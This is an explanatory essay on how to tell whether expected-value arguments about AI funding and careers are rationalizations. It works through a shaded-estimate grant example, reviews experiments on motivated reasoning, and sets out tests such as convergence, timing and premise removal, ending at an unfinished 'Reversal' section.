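# How to tell whether an expected-value argument about AI priorities is a rationalization

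## How a preferred conclusion can enter an expected-value argument

Someone making an expected-value argument lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives each outcome a probability and a value. They multiply each outcome's probability by its value, add up the products to get the option's expected value, and recommend the option with the highest total. For example, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £100 has an expected value of £10, so it is worth buying at £8 but not at £12, at least for somebody who can afford to lose the money.

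People often use expected-value arguments to justify decisions about artificial intelligence. A foundation may use one to justify a grant, a company to justify building a system it considers dangerous, and an engineer to justify working at that company. Critics sometimes reply that money, status, loyalty or taste settled the decision before anyone did the calculation. They are accusing the decision-maker of rationalization, which means giving reasons for a choice made on other grounds, whether or not one notices doing so. The accusation is easy to make but hard to check, and it applies as readily to people who dismiss the dangers of AI as to people who fear them. Judging it requires some idea of how a preference could affect the calculation.

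Many of these calculations come from effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charities that uses evidence and explicit reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Its members look for counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. A charity has almost no counterfactual impact if it vaccinates a thousand children whom the state would have vaccinated the following week. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which estimates the cost-effectiveness of projects in AI security, includes a crude version of this idea in its formula. It divides a project's average importance score by its average effort, and then by the number of existing efforts plus one. If three teams are already at work, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. The formula treats all four teams as equal because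 there is no information about their relative capacity.

People make expected-value arguments about AI because the stakes are enormous. Much of the debate concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. About eight billion people are alive, so reducing the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, not counting future generations. A benefit that large can outweigh almost any downside.

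The probabilities, though, are guesses, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a bare extinction probability can look precise even when two people who quote different figures have different time horizons, safeguards or chances of recovery in mind. Feedback is also slow or absent. An insurer who misprices fire risk finds out from the claims, but a funder who believes that a grant cut extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point will probably never find out whether it did. A reader commenting on *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an essay about why people deceive themselves, argues that reality seldom proves anybody wrong about how hard it is to align AI with the goals people intend, so what people would like to be true works as a tiebreaker.

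### A grant that changes sign

Take an invented case. A foundation is considering a grant to an AI company. The money might buy influence over the company's safety work, or it might just help the company go faster. The foundation's analyst puts a 10% chance on the grant cutting existential risk by 2 percentage points and a 30% chance on its raising the risk by 1 point. Otherwise it changes nothing. The expected reduction in risk is

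0.10 × 2 − 0.30 × 1 = −0.10 percentage points,

so on these numbers the grant does harm. Now move each of the four inputs by a factor of 1.3 in the direction that favours the grant.

| Input | First estimate | Moved by a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grant helps | 10% | 13% |
| Cut in risk if it helps | 2 points | 2.6 points |
| Chance that the grant harms | 30% | 23% |
| Rise in risk if it harms | 1 point | 0.77 points |
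| Expected reduction in risk | −0.10 points | +0.16 points |

The grant has gone from harmful to worthwhile, though each change looks reasonable alone. Someone whose estimate is 10% would hardly object to a colleague's 13%. This is shading, which means moving several estimates slightly in the preferred direction. Here, changing all four inputs by a factor of about 1.11 would be enough to bring the total to zero, whereas changing only one would take a factor of 1.5.

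That gap matters to reviewers of the finished argument, who commonly vary one assumption at a time. A reviewer who starts from the right-hand column and returns any one input to its first estimate still gets a positive total, between +0.08 and +0.11, and may well report that the result is robust. Shading works just as well for an opponent of the grant, since moving the same four inputs by 1.3 the other way lowers the expected result to −0.39.

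The grant example is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts one uncertain quantity from another of similar size. In a long chain of multiplications, small errors compound. An estimate of what a research programme is worth might multiply the number of people at stake by the chance that dangerous AI arrives this century, the chance that it then goes badly, the share of the problem that research could fix, and so on, for eight factors in total. If each factor is 20% too high, the product is about 4.3 (1.2⁸) times what it should be. The sign stays the same, but a project worth a quarter as much as its rival now looks better. If an advocate multiplies each of the eight factors by 1.2 and a sceptic divides each by 1.2, their estimates end up more than eighteen times apart, even though no single disagreement between them seems worth arguing about.

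Ordinary mistakes usually distort the product less, because they partly cancel. If each of the eight factors were off by 20% in a random direction, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. The chance that all eight errors would favour the preferred answer is 1 in 256.

### Wanting an answer and wanting the right answer

The errors could line up through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which wanting a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or accepts evidence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the classic account by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), reviews a large body of experiments and distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct answer, whatever it is, and uses the ways of thinking that seem most appropriate to the problem, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses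 those most likely to produce it.

Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept it only if they can. The bias comes from how they build the case. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and combine some of them into new theories, without recalling other things they know. Everything they find may be true, which is why they feel objective. They don't realize that if they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they would have remembered different facts and might have justified that conclusion instead.

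How a wish influences the search is less clear. One possibility Kunda raises is that it only determines which question the analyst asks. An analyst who hopes to approve the grant asks "Would this make the company safer?" and looks for ways it would, because people testing any idea tend to look for instances that fit it. On this view, no motive is needed to explain the rest of the search. Alternatively, the wish may also lead the analyst to keep asking slanted questions until one produces the desired answer. Kunda left the matter open and conceded that the case for biased memory search was "by no means ironclad", since most of the evidence was indirect.

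In some fields, the need to make a conclusion look justifiable restrains people. An engineer who wants a cheaper bridge still has to look up the strength of steel. But no table gives the probability that a grant will make an AI company more careful, so both 10% and 13% look justifiable. The restraint also applies to each input separately, so every input can look justifiable even when the total has changed sign, as in the grant example. An expected-value argument about AI is therefore close to the worst case for Kunda's limit, because it has many inputs, each with a wide range of defensible values, and its conclusion depends on all of them together.

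Kunda noted that wanting to be accurate reduces bias only when people have a better method available and recognize it as better. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat the desire for the right answer and the desire for a particular answer as separate quantities, so both can be strong in the same person. For example, a researcher at an AI company may care a great deal about estimating extinction risk correctly and also need to believe that the company is lowering it.

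Besides money, Hutmacher and colleagues list threats to a person's identity or self-image, the wish to save effort, and enjoyment of an activity as sources of directional goals. Someone who enjoys coffee, for example, may not want to believe that it is unhealthy. Some psychologists think that even this case comes down to identity, because being a coffee drinker is part of how the person sees themselves. Hutmacher and colleagues find that idea attractive but want more evidence that it covers every case. If it is even roughly right, a list of salaries and shareholdings will miss much of the motive in disputes about AI, because someone with no financial stake may have spent ten years telling colleagues that AI will kill everyone, or that it is hype.

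### Where the bias gets in

A preferred conclusion can enter through the choice of options, before anyone writes down a number, because an expected-value argument ranks only the options it lists. A grant to an AI company may look good compared with leaving the money in the bank, but poor compared with giving the same sum to independent researchers or making the same grant a year later. An engineer who compares a job at an AI company with doing nothing about AI has probably left out the jobs that were the real alternatives. Leaving out an outcome distorts the result even more than shading an estimate, because it amounts to giving that outcome a probability of zero. In the grant example, leaving out the harmful outcome raises the expected reduction in risk to +0.20 points, even though every other estimate stays the same.

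A preferred conclusion enters an expected-value argument through the choice of inputs. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, quotes an anonymous comment from a blog discussion of conflicts of interest in science. In the 1990s the commenter had consulted for a startup that was developing a medical device. The company was honest, applied no pressure and had no contractual right to see publications in advance, but it paid well and provided good dinners and travel to nice places. The consultant felt objective throughout. About ten years after the relationship had ended on friendly terms, the consultant reread the resulting cost-effectiveness analysis and found that the choices had slightly favoured the device "at virtually every decision point". The "base case", the scenario that an analysis presents as its central estimate, was closer to a best case. Peer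 reviewers had caught none of this, because each estimate was reasonable.

This is one unverified recollection, so it can't show how common the pattern is. It is still useful, partly because the writer had nothing obvious to gain by it, and partly because it closely matches Kunda's account: there was no pressure and no awareness, and every step had a justification. The consultant remarked that cost-effectiveness analyses contain far more "forking paths" than most researchers imagine. Gelman and Loken (2013) use the same image in *The garden of forking paths*, where they argue that researchers can mislead themselves even when they run a single analysis and never go fishing for a result, because the details of the analysis depend on how the data happened to look, and other data would have led to other choices. An expected-value calculation about AI may involve little or no data, but the analyst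 can watch the running total, which can influence later choices in the same way.

Moral weights, the values that turn different outcomes into one currency, offer more room still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the standard identity for a harmful event E with loss L,

expected loss = P(E) × (average loss if E happens),

and adds that the identity puts no agreed value on humanity's future. Somebody has to choose one, and the choice can decide the result. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*  (2025) there is a summary of a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which explosive growth from AI outweighs the existential risk it brings only under certain assumptions. Either people expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal, or their well-being rises with something close to the logarithm of income, so that each doubling is worth about as much as the last however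 rich they already are. No survey has measured the well-being of people a hundred times richer than anyone now alive.

A scoring scale determines how much each difference between ratings counts, so changing the scale can change which project ranks first. *AI Security Priorities* collected importance scores from 1 to 5 and converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Suppose two raters give one project a 5 and a 1, and both give another project a 4. On the original scale, the second project has the higher average, 4 to 3. If the scores are converted before averaging, the first project leads 45 to 10. The paper had a decent reason for its conversion, which followed the wording of the raters' guide. But an analyst who chose the scale after seeing the scores could choose one that put their preferred project first.

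A preferred conclusion can also affect when an analyst stops checking. An analyst who was hoping for a positive figure and gets −0.10 will go back over the work. Such calculations nearly always contain a mistake or an overcautious guess, so the analyst corrects one, then another, reaches +0.05, and stops. Even if each correction is a real improvement, the final figure is biased because the mistakes that made the grant look better are still in it.

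Readers can do this too. In *How does a Nobel-prize-winning economist become a victim of bog-standard selection bias?* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed a study that estimated the benefits of an early-childhood programme at 7.3 times its costs. Gelman thought the study's methods inflated the result, and observed that anyone who already supports such programmes has a motive not to worry much about the details. He said he was not accusing the researchers of this. He also noted that the estimate could be seven times too high and the programme would still pay for itself. Finding bias in an argument therefore refutes its conclusion only if correcting the bias would move an uncertain input past its break-even value, the value at which the conclusion reverses.

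A preferred conclusion can also shape an argument made without numbers. Zhang observes that effective altruists outside global health had largely moved from explicit calculations to judgement and context by 2021, and suspects that this made bias harder to spot. A verbal case for the grant would contain the same four guesses, but readers could not multiply any of them by 1.3 to see how the result changes.

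### Deceit, error and selection effects

A biased total can have other causes, such as deceit, and critics who overlook them make unfair accusations. Gelman, in *Drug-funded profs push drugs* (2017), distinguishes bad science that comes from careerism and naivety from "flat-out corruption". A liar publishes a figure they don't believe, whereas the medical-device consultant believed the published figure. Private emails or notes may therefore expose a liar but will do little to expose a motivated reasoner, whose private beliefs match the published ones. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* goes further and argues that motivated reasoning is mainly about fooling oneself. Its example is a person playing a computer game at ten at night who decides that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, even though there is nobody else to persuade. The essay contrasts this with the more familiar theory that self-deception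 evolved because it helps people in their dealings with others, but allows that some cases fit that theory.

Honest error is more common than either, and an error by itself is not evidence of motive. A misplaced decimal point can favour the grant or count against it. Only a run of mistakes in the same direction is grounds for suspicion, and even that can have an innocent explanation. One is the optimizer's curse, in which the best-looking of many noisy estimates tends to be too high even when every estimate is unbiased.

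A preferred conclusion can also enter through a selection effect, in which the arguments one hears are skewed by who chooses to make them. Zhang gives the example of a friend in cryptocurrency who remarked that most of the new startups made business sense only if bitcoin had a high enough chance of rising about fivefold. The people who work in them will therefore be unusually optimistic about bitcoin, even if everyone started from an honest, unbiased guess.

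The same thing can happen around a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable AI models. Imagine a hundred engineers who each make an honest but noisy estimate of how much working there reduces existential risk. Suppose the true effect is zero and the estimates scatter evenly around it, so about fifty are positive. Those fifty engineers take the jobs, and some later write essays explaining why. An outsider who reads the essays finds capable people agreeing almost unanimously that the work reduces risk, even though none of them reasoned badly. Critics of AI risk are also a selected group, because most people who find the idea silly don't care enough to write about it.

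Disclosing interests does little to solve this. In the comments on Gelman's post about drug-funded research, one reader argued that transparency eliminates the problem because anyone can then scrutinize the methods. Another replied that when every study in an area has the same kind of sponsor, knowing who paid still leaves a doctor with no better evidence to use. Unbiased analysts would not solve it either if funders, journals or employers pass on only the answers they like.

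In practice the explanations overlap. The fifty engineers start with an honest belief, then acquire salaries, friends and reputations that depend on it. Hutmacher and colleagues say it is still an open problem in their field to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivated reasoning or some other process, even in experiments, where the researcher controls what people see. A critic of a published calculation about AI usually has only the calculation, the name of the person who made it and some idea of what that person stood to gain.

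## Experiments on people who reach convenient conclusions

Unlike the critic of a published calculation, an experimenter can give two groups of people the same evidence, change only which conclusion would suit them, and measure how much their answers differ. This is hard to do well, because whatever changes what people want to be true also tends to change what they have reason to expect.

### Waiting for a better result

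For *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. According to the research blog Decision Science News, some were told that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. The people hoping for green watched it for much longer before they accepted the result.

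In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of unflattering information one at a time, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. According to Decision Science News, those who liked the student kept turning over cards to look for something nice to say about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. The analyst who kept correcting the grant calculation only until it came out positive was doing much the same.

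The people watching the strip may have had a good reason to wait. Suppose one person in twenty has the deficiency and the test is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 people, 45 get a correct bad result and 95 get a false one, so a bad result is wrong about two times in three. A good result is wrong only 5 times in 860. A doctor with no feelings either way would repeat the test after a bad result and accept a good one. Edwards and Smith (1996) called it widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinize information, and this can happen without any wish to be healthy. The saliva experiment therefore can't show whether people waited because they wanted to be healthy or because they had good reason to believe they were.

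### Counting lives for some victims only

In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fixing the outcome in advance and asking only whether the act was right. In their first experiment, a man throws a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Some students read that "Tyrone Payton" was killed to save members of the New York Philharmonic. Others read that "Chip Ellsworth III" was killed to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students then rated the act and general statements about whether killing an innocent person can serve a greater good. A high score meant they endorsed consequentialism, the view that an act's results decide whether it is right.

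Some expected-value arguments rely on the assumption that a large gain to some people can outweigh a loss to others. Someone who accepts that assumption in one case and rejects it in the next has decided whether the calculation applies before doing it.

Liberal students endorsed consequentialism more strongly when the victim had a White-sounding name, while more conservative students gave similar answers for either name. A lifeboat story that changed only the victim's name produced the same pattern. In a story about an attack in Iraq that foreseeably kills civilians, it was the conservatives whose answers depended on who the victims were.

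| Experiment | Participants | What differed | Whose answers shifted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 88 students | Names of victim and orchestra | Liberals | 0.03 |
| Lifeboat | 176 students and other adults | Name of victim | Liberals | 0.03 |
| Both trolley versions in turn | 38 students | Which version came first | Liberals | 0.03 |
| Attack in Iraq | 144 students | Iraqi or American civilians | Conservatives | below 0.01 |
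| Attack in Iraq, after a word puzzle | 92 students | Patriotic or multicultural words; nationality of civilians | Those given patriotic words, when the victims were Iraqi | 0.05 |

(The p-value is the chance of a shift at least this large if the true effect were zero.)

Few people defended treating victims differently by race. Of 238 students in a preliminary survey, 87% said that a victim's race was irrelevant to whether harming them could be justified. In the lifeboat experiment, 92% of the non-student participants said they would have answered the same way if the victim had been of another race.

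The experiment in which students saw both versions shows why consistency is poor evidence of impartiality. Liberals who considered Chip first scored 0.19 standard deviations above the sample's average for both victims. Liberals who considered Tyrone first scored 0.45 below the average for him and 0.51 below it for Chip. They settled on a principle that suited the first case and stuck to it. Of the 38 students, 24 gave the same scores both times. A funder who applies one rule consistently to ten grants may still have chosen the rule because it favored the first.

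The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The test for the order of the stories has 68 degrees of freedom, the number you get by treating the 76 sets of answers from 38 students as independent. Each student's two sets were almost identical, so this roughly doubles the apparent evidence, and a corrected p-value would be nearer 0.13 than 0.03. Four of the five p-values in the table also lie between 0.03 and 0.05. Repeated tests of a solid effect usually produce some much smaller p-values, so a cluster like this can be a sign, though not proof, that less successful analyses went unreported.

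Two of the experiments have further problems. The word puzzle was meant to create a preference by showing students words such as "flag" or "diversity", but other laboratories have often failed to reproduce effects of that kind. In the Iraq story, conservatives may simply have trusted American commanders more than insurgents to judge correctly that an attack would save lives. The trolley and lifeboat results, which concern liberals, are the best evidence.

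### When a wrong act also seems useless

In real decisions, people have to estimate the outcomes themselves. Someone who thinks an act is wrong in itself but would do a lot of good faces an uncomfortable conflict, and Liu and Ditto (2013) argue in *What Dilemma?* that people often resolve it by changing what they believe about the consequences. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning*, their studies ranged from variants of the trolley problem to evidence on stem cell research. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good they expected it to do.

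People who condemn executions also tend to doubt that they deter murder, but the doubt could be the reason they condemn them. To test whether moral views also affect factual beliefs, Liu and Ditto had people read essays arguing that capital punishment was moral or immoral in itself, with no information about its effects. The essays still changed what readers believed about its costs and benefits. This may not have been rationalization, because a reader could reasonably infer that a practice with a strong moral case against it probably has other faults too.

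An expected-value argument about AI depends on beliefs about costs and benefits. Someone who considers it arrogant to build superhuman AI may put the chance of disaster too high and the medical benefits too low. Someone who thinks governments have no business restricting research may do the reverse. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that fitting factual beliefs to moral views makes political conflict worse, because groups that differ in their values come to differ about the facts too.

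### Risk as a reason to keep the money

*Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) tested 100 Stanford undergraduates who, unlike Liu and Ditto's participants, had money at stake. Each first chose repeatedly between $10 for themselves and a donation to the American Red Cross that rose from $0 to $30. The donation at which they switched showed how much the Red Cross had to receive for them to value it as much as $10 of their own, and the average was $17.30. Forty-two students never switched and one answered inconsistently, so the main analysis covers the other 57.

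Exley then introduced risk. In some choices, both options were donations to the Red Cross, one risky and one certain. A 5% chance that the risky donation would come to nothing lowered its value to the student by 8%. In other choices, the student compared the risky donation with money for themselves, and the same 5% risk lowered its value by 32%. A donation that had been worth $10 of the student's own money was now worth about $6.80, although its expected value had fallen by only 5%.

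Even if the students didn't trust the experimenter or the Red Cross to pass the money on, that wouldn't explain why their own gamble became more attractive to them. A 50% chance of getting nothing normally cut the value of a lottery by about half, whoever stood to win it. When choosing between themselves and the charity, the students marked down the charity's lottery by 60% and their own by only 40%.

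Differences in prior belief can't explain it either, because Exley stated the odds and compared each student's choices with that same student's other choices. The result also held in a smaller study in which the money went to another student instead of the charity. The sample is still narrow, and the main figures leave out the students who were least willing to give, though the effect was larger when Exley included them.

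People deciding whether to fund AI safety research aren't told its odds of success, but Villeval and co-authors found that people used unknown odds as an excuse not to give about as much as known ones. "It might achieve nothing" is true of almost every project in the field, so the excuse is nearly always available. The objection may be sound, but Exley's experiment gives a reason to ask whether the donor would weigh it as heavily if the money were going to charity anyway.

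### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

Exley's students knew the odds, but most disputes are about what the odds are. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) studied how having a stake in a dispute affects how people read ambiguous evidence. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a car driver. One member of each pair bargained as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver, using $1 of real money for every $10,000 in the case. They had thirty minutes to agree on a payment, and delay cost both of them legal fees. If they failed to agree, the payment was the $30,560 that a real judge had awarded based on the same materials.

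Before bargaining, each person guessed the judge's award and named the settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor's (2006) lecture notes on the experiment, mentions a $1 bonus for guessing within $5,000 of the actual award, which gave people a reason to guess honestly. The researchers told some pairs their roles before they read the file, and told the rest only after they had read it and written down their guesses.

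This design isolates the effect of having a stake. The researchers assigned the parts at random, so people who distrusted motorcyclists were as likely to end up on one side as the other. They also randomized whether people learned their part before or after reading the file. In earlier experiments, pairs whose guesses were further apart had settled less often, but that may have been because quarrelsome people make extreme guesses and also bargain badly. Random assignment should spread quarrelsome people evenly between the two timings. By the time they bargained, all the pairs had the same file and the same money at stake, and differed only in whether they had known, while reading, which answer would earn them more.

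When people learned their side first, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. According to Autor's notes, the hypothesis behind the design was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they've already made. People who work for AI companies or for campaigns to ban AI have usually learned which side they are on before reading most of the evidence about AI's risks.

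The size of the effect is doubtful. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their side first, but the effect was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis compared the hypothesis of an effect with the hypothesis of none, and shifted most of the credibility to no effect. They still judged the replication successful, partly because people's self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. That judgement seems a little generous. The direction of the effect is plausible, but there is little reason to expect a gap as wide as 28% to 6% elsewhere.

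*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a remedy using the same case. All 98 business students learned their roles first. In the ordinary version, students playing the motorcyclist guessed that the judge would award an average of $21,783 more than students playing the driver did, and 9 of 26 pairs failed to settle. When students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing, the gap was $4,676, and 1 of 23 pairs failed to settle.

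The instructions also told each side that the judge's award is often worse than people in their position expect, so some students may just have moved their guesses in that direction. But in the researchers' earlier work, a warning alone had no effect. People who learned about the bias expected to find it in their opponents and seemed to think they were immune themselves.

### Prior beliefs and skill with numbers

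Much of the research on motivated reasoning concerns politics. In a typical experiment, Democrats and Republicans read evidence that favours one party's position or the other's, and each group judges the evidence for its own side to be sounder. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this can't show that a motive caused the difference. Experimenters can randomize the evidence but not people's party, and members of different parties also start with different beliefs about the facts because they have read different things and trusted different people.

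A reasonable person trusts a report less if it contradicts a lot of earlier evidence. If a thermometer in a freezer reads 30°C, the thermometer is probably broken. Two people who want only the truth can therefore disagree about how good the same study is. An engineer who has good reasons to think AI systems are controllable will look harder for flaws in an experiment that suggests otherwise, and a critic who notices only the extra scrutiny will wrongly call it rationalization.

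The objection applies to the saliva test and to the Iraq story, but not to Exley's lotteries or to the randomly assigned lawsuit. It also doesn't prove that partisans are unbiased. A prior belief may itself come from years of convenient reading, and treating it as unbiased would then hide the bias. Tappin and colleagues show that the usual political experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

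The same dispute affects a finding that people often cite against clever opponents. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) gave about 1,100 American adults a table of invented results about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream table more accurately. With the gun ban table, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the partisan gap was widest among the most numerate.

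An example in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) shows how this might happen. Crime rises in 223 cities with gun control and falls in 75. In cities without gun control, it rises in 107 and falls in 21. Crime therefore rises in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%, compared with 84% of those without), but gun control looks bad at a glance because 223 is more than 107. A numerate supporter of gun control dislikes this first impression and works out the percentages, while an equally numerate opponent is content with it and stops.

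Later tests have cast doubt on the theory. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran a pre-registered test on a large random sample of Americans, using gun control and four other polarizing topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it agreed with their political identity. But this gap was no wider among more numerate people, who did better whether or not the right answer suited their politics or prior beliefs.

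In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people interpreted similar tables on subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) found, by contrast, that people favoured results that matched their attitudes. More numerate people judged its two fictitious studies more evenly, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how strongly people favoured their own side.

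These experiments give little support to the claim that intelligent people are just better at rationalizing, at least where intelligence means skill with numbers. Numeracy helps people read a table correctly. It offers less protection against rationalization in an expected-value argument about AI, because an analyst guessing at the effects of a grant doesn't have a table with everything needed to work out the right answer, as the participants did.

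### From students to decision-makers

Most participants in the experiments on principles, donations and bargaining were students, playing for a few dollars or course credit. There is some evidence that professionals behave the same way. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that asked negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other school districts were comparable to their own. It found self-serving ideas of fairness on both sides. As Autor points out, though, some of the answers may have been tactical, and the study was not an experiment.

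Experience would help if it showed people their mistakes. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff doubt that it often does even in law, where a negotiator would have to go to trial repeatedly, do worse than expected each time, and blame their own judgement rather than the judges. Someone who makes a single large decision about AI gets no such feedback. But they may have months to think and colleagues who argue back, which Exley's students did not. Nobody has measured which difference matters more. The people who run AI companies, or campaign against them, also weren't assigned to their side at random.

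Even a perfectly measured average would not show whether bias changed a particular person's answer. A 9.3-point gap means that political identity changed a net total of about nine answers in a hundred. Most people would have given the same answer whatever their politics, and the researchers could detect the gap only because they knew the right answer and had hundreds of people to compare. An executive who owns shares in an AI company and puts the risk of extinction at 2% might have said 2% without the shares, but researchers can't rerun the executive's career to find out.

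## Tests that can be applied to a single argument

A critic can still ask how likely a published argument would be if motivated reasoning had produced it, and how likely it would be otherwise. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns the two answers into a single adjustment:

odds of motivated reasoning after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with motivated reasoning ÷ chance of the evidence without it).

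Suppose that motivated reasoners reach the conclusion that suits them 90% of the time, and that people with no such motive reach the same conclusion 50% of the time. A convenient conclusion then multiplies the odds of motivated reasoning by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. A critic who started with a 20% estimate of motivated reasoning should raise it to 31%. These percentages are invented, and the 50% may be too low, because people tend to take jobs that fit what they already believe. If the figure were 80%, the multiplier would be about 1.1. The convenience of a conclusion is therefore very weak evidence by itself. A critic also needs signs that honest reasoners would show less often, and there are six places to look for them.

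### Convergence

In Lewis (2016), *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, an opera lover called Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is best for that too.

Lewis explains why it would be surprising if the same charity were best for both the arts and welfare. If every charity were scored on both goals, the scores would probably correlate to some extent, much as fast runners tend to throw far. But the fastest runner is seldom the best thrower, partly because elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Chance also makes a single winner less likely, because welfare depends on many things besides the arts, and among all the charities that are merely good for the arts, one will probably do very well on those other things.

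If 100 charities have bell-shaped scores for the arts and for welfare, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, the best charity for the arts will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that goal. It will typically be half as far above average on welfare, or around eleventh. Its chance of also being best for welfare is about one in nine, compared with one in a hundred if the scores were unrelated. Learning that the opera is best for the arts therefore makes it more likely to be best for welfare, but Oliver is still probably wrong that it is best for both.

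It is less surprising for one option to be best for two goals when there are few options, when the goals are closely related (the best sprinter over 100 metres may well be the best over 200), or when a few options are far better than the rest. An engineer with two job offers could easily find that one both pays more and does more for safety. It is also unsurprising for an option to be best for one goal and fairly good for another. It is suspicious when an engineer joins an AI company for the salary, later becomes convinced that existential risk matters more than anything else, and then concludes that staying on the same team is the best way to reduce it.

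Lewis also looks at where such arguments stop. Some supporters of animal charities accept that the far future matters most but say these charities are still the best choice, because they have good long-term side effects and direct work on the far future is speculative. But the side effects are speculative too, and Lewis found hardly any work comparing them with direct work. If long-term effects were now the main reason to give, these supporters would probably have changed which animal projects they backed, but they usually didn't.

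The test can give the wrong result because people often have to argue for the cause they work on. In a comment on the essay, the head of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages donations to effective charities, reported being deeply uncertain which cause was best. But event organisers and others expected the head to argue for prioritising global poverty, so listeners could mistake a deliberate attempt to present the best arguments for rationalization. The head added that people who keep defending one view may end up believing it.

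### Timing

An interest can't have caused a belief that came before it. Imagine two researchers who both say it is safe to let anyone download powerful AI models. One published this view in 2019 and in 2024 joined a company that releases its models. The other first expressed it three months after joining such a company. The second researcher deserves more suspicion because the job could have influenced the view. Knowing their side had a similar effect on bargainers, who settled less often when they learned it before reading the case file than when they learned it afterward.

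The dates have to come from a record made at the time, because Oliver may sincerely remember studying human welfare first and coming to the opera afterwards even if he didn't. Lewis thinks many such claims, perhaps most, are mistaken, but that it is hard to show which.

A belief that someone held before being paid for it can still be biased. The researcher who wrote in 2019 may already have wanted a reputation for defending openness. All fifty engineers who took jobs at the imaginary AI company believed in its work before it paid them, but as a group they were still too optimistic. Conversely, the researcher who changed their mind after three months may have learned something on the job that outsiders don't know.

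To separate inside knowledge from bias, Lewis suggests comparing groups. If insiders have a record of anticipating how expert opinion will change in related fields, they may know more than outsiders. If people who came to the opera before they thought about human welfare agree with Oliver more often than people who did the reverse, one of the two groups is probably biased. Lewis also considers watching which way well-informed people change their views, but this test can mislead. Poverty charities are much better known than far-future causes, so most people encounter them first and can only move away from them. That could explain why more effective altruists seemed to move from global poverty to far-future causes than the other way, even if the far-future causes are no better.

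### Premise removal

If an argument multiplies several factors and one of them turns out to be half as large as its author thought, the total should halve. If the total stays the same, the author must have raised something else.

Suppose a think tank opposes a law requiring licences for AI developers, arguing that they would cost every small firm $2 million. The government then exempts small firms, but the think tank still opposes the law just as strongly, now arguing that the exemption would be hard to police. The new objection may be sound, but the think tank's opposition evidently didn't depend on the cost to small firms.

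The same thing can happen when somebody accepts a new premise, and Lewis advises Eleanor to watch for it in herself. She should be suspicious if she becomes convinced that the far future matters enormously but keeps the same career and charities and only finds new reasons for them.

An advocate can also have good reasons to keep a conclusion after one of its premises fails. The think tank may have had three objections from the start, each strong enough alone. A project thought to be worth ten times its cost is still worth doing if it turns out to be worth only five times as much. A critic should therefore check whether the advocate's enthusiasm or estimate has fallen, even if the recommendation hasn't changed. The test works best when the advocate said beforehand which premises the conclusion depended on. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether the advocate held a second reason all along or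 came up with it after the first one failed.

### Reversal

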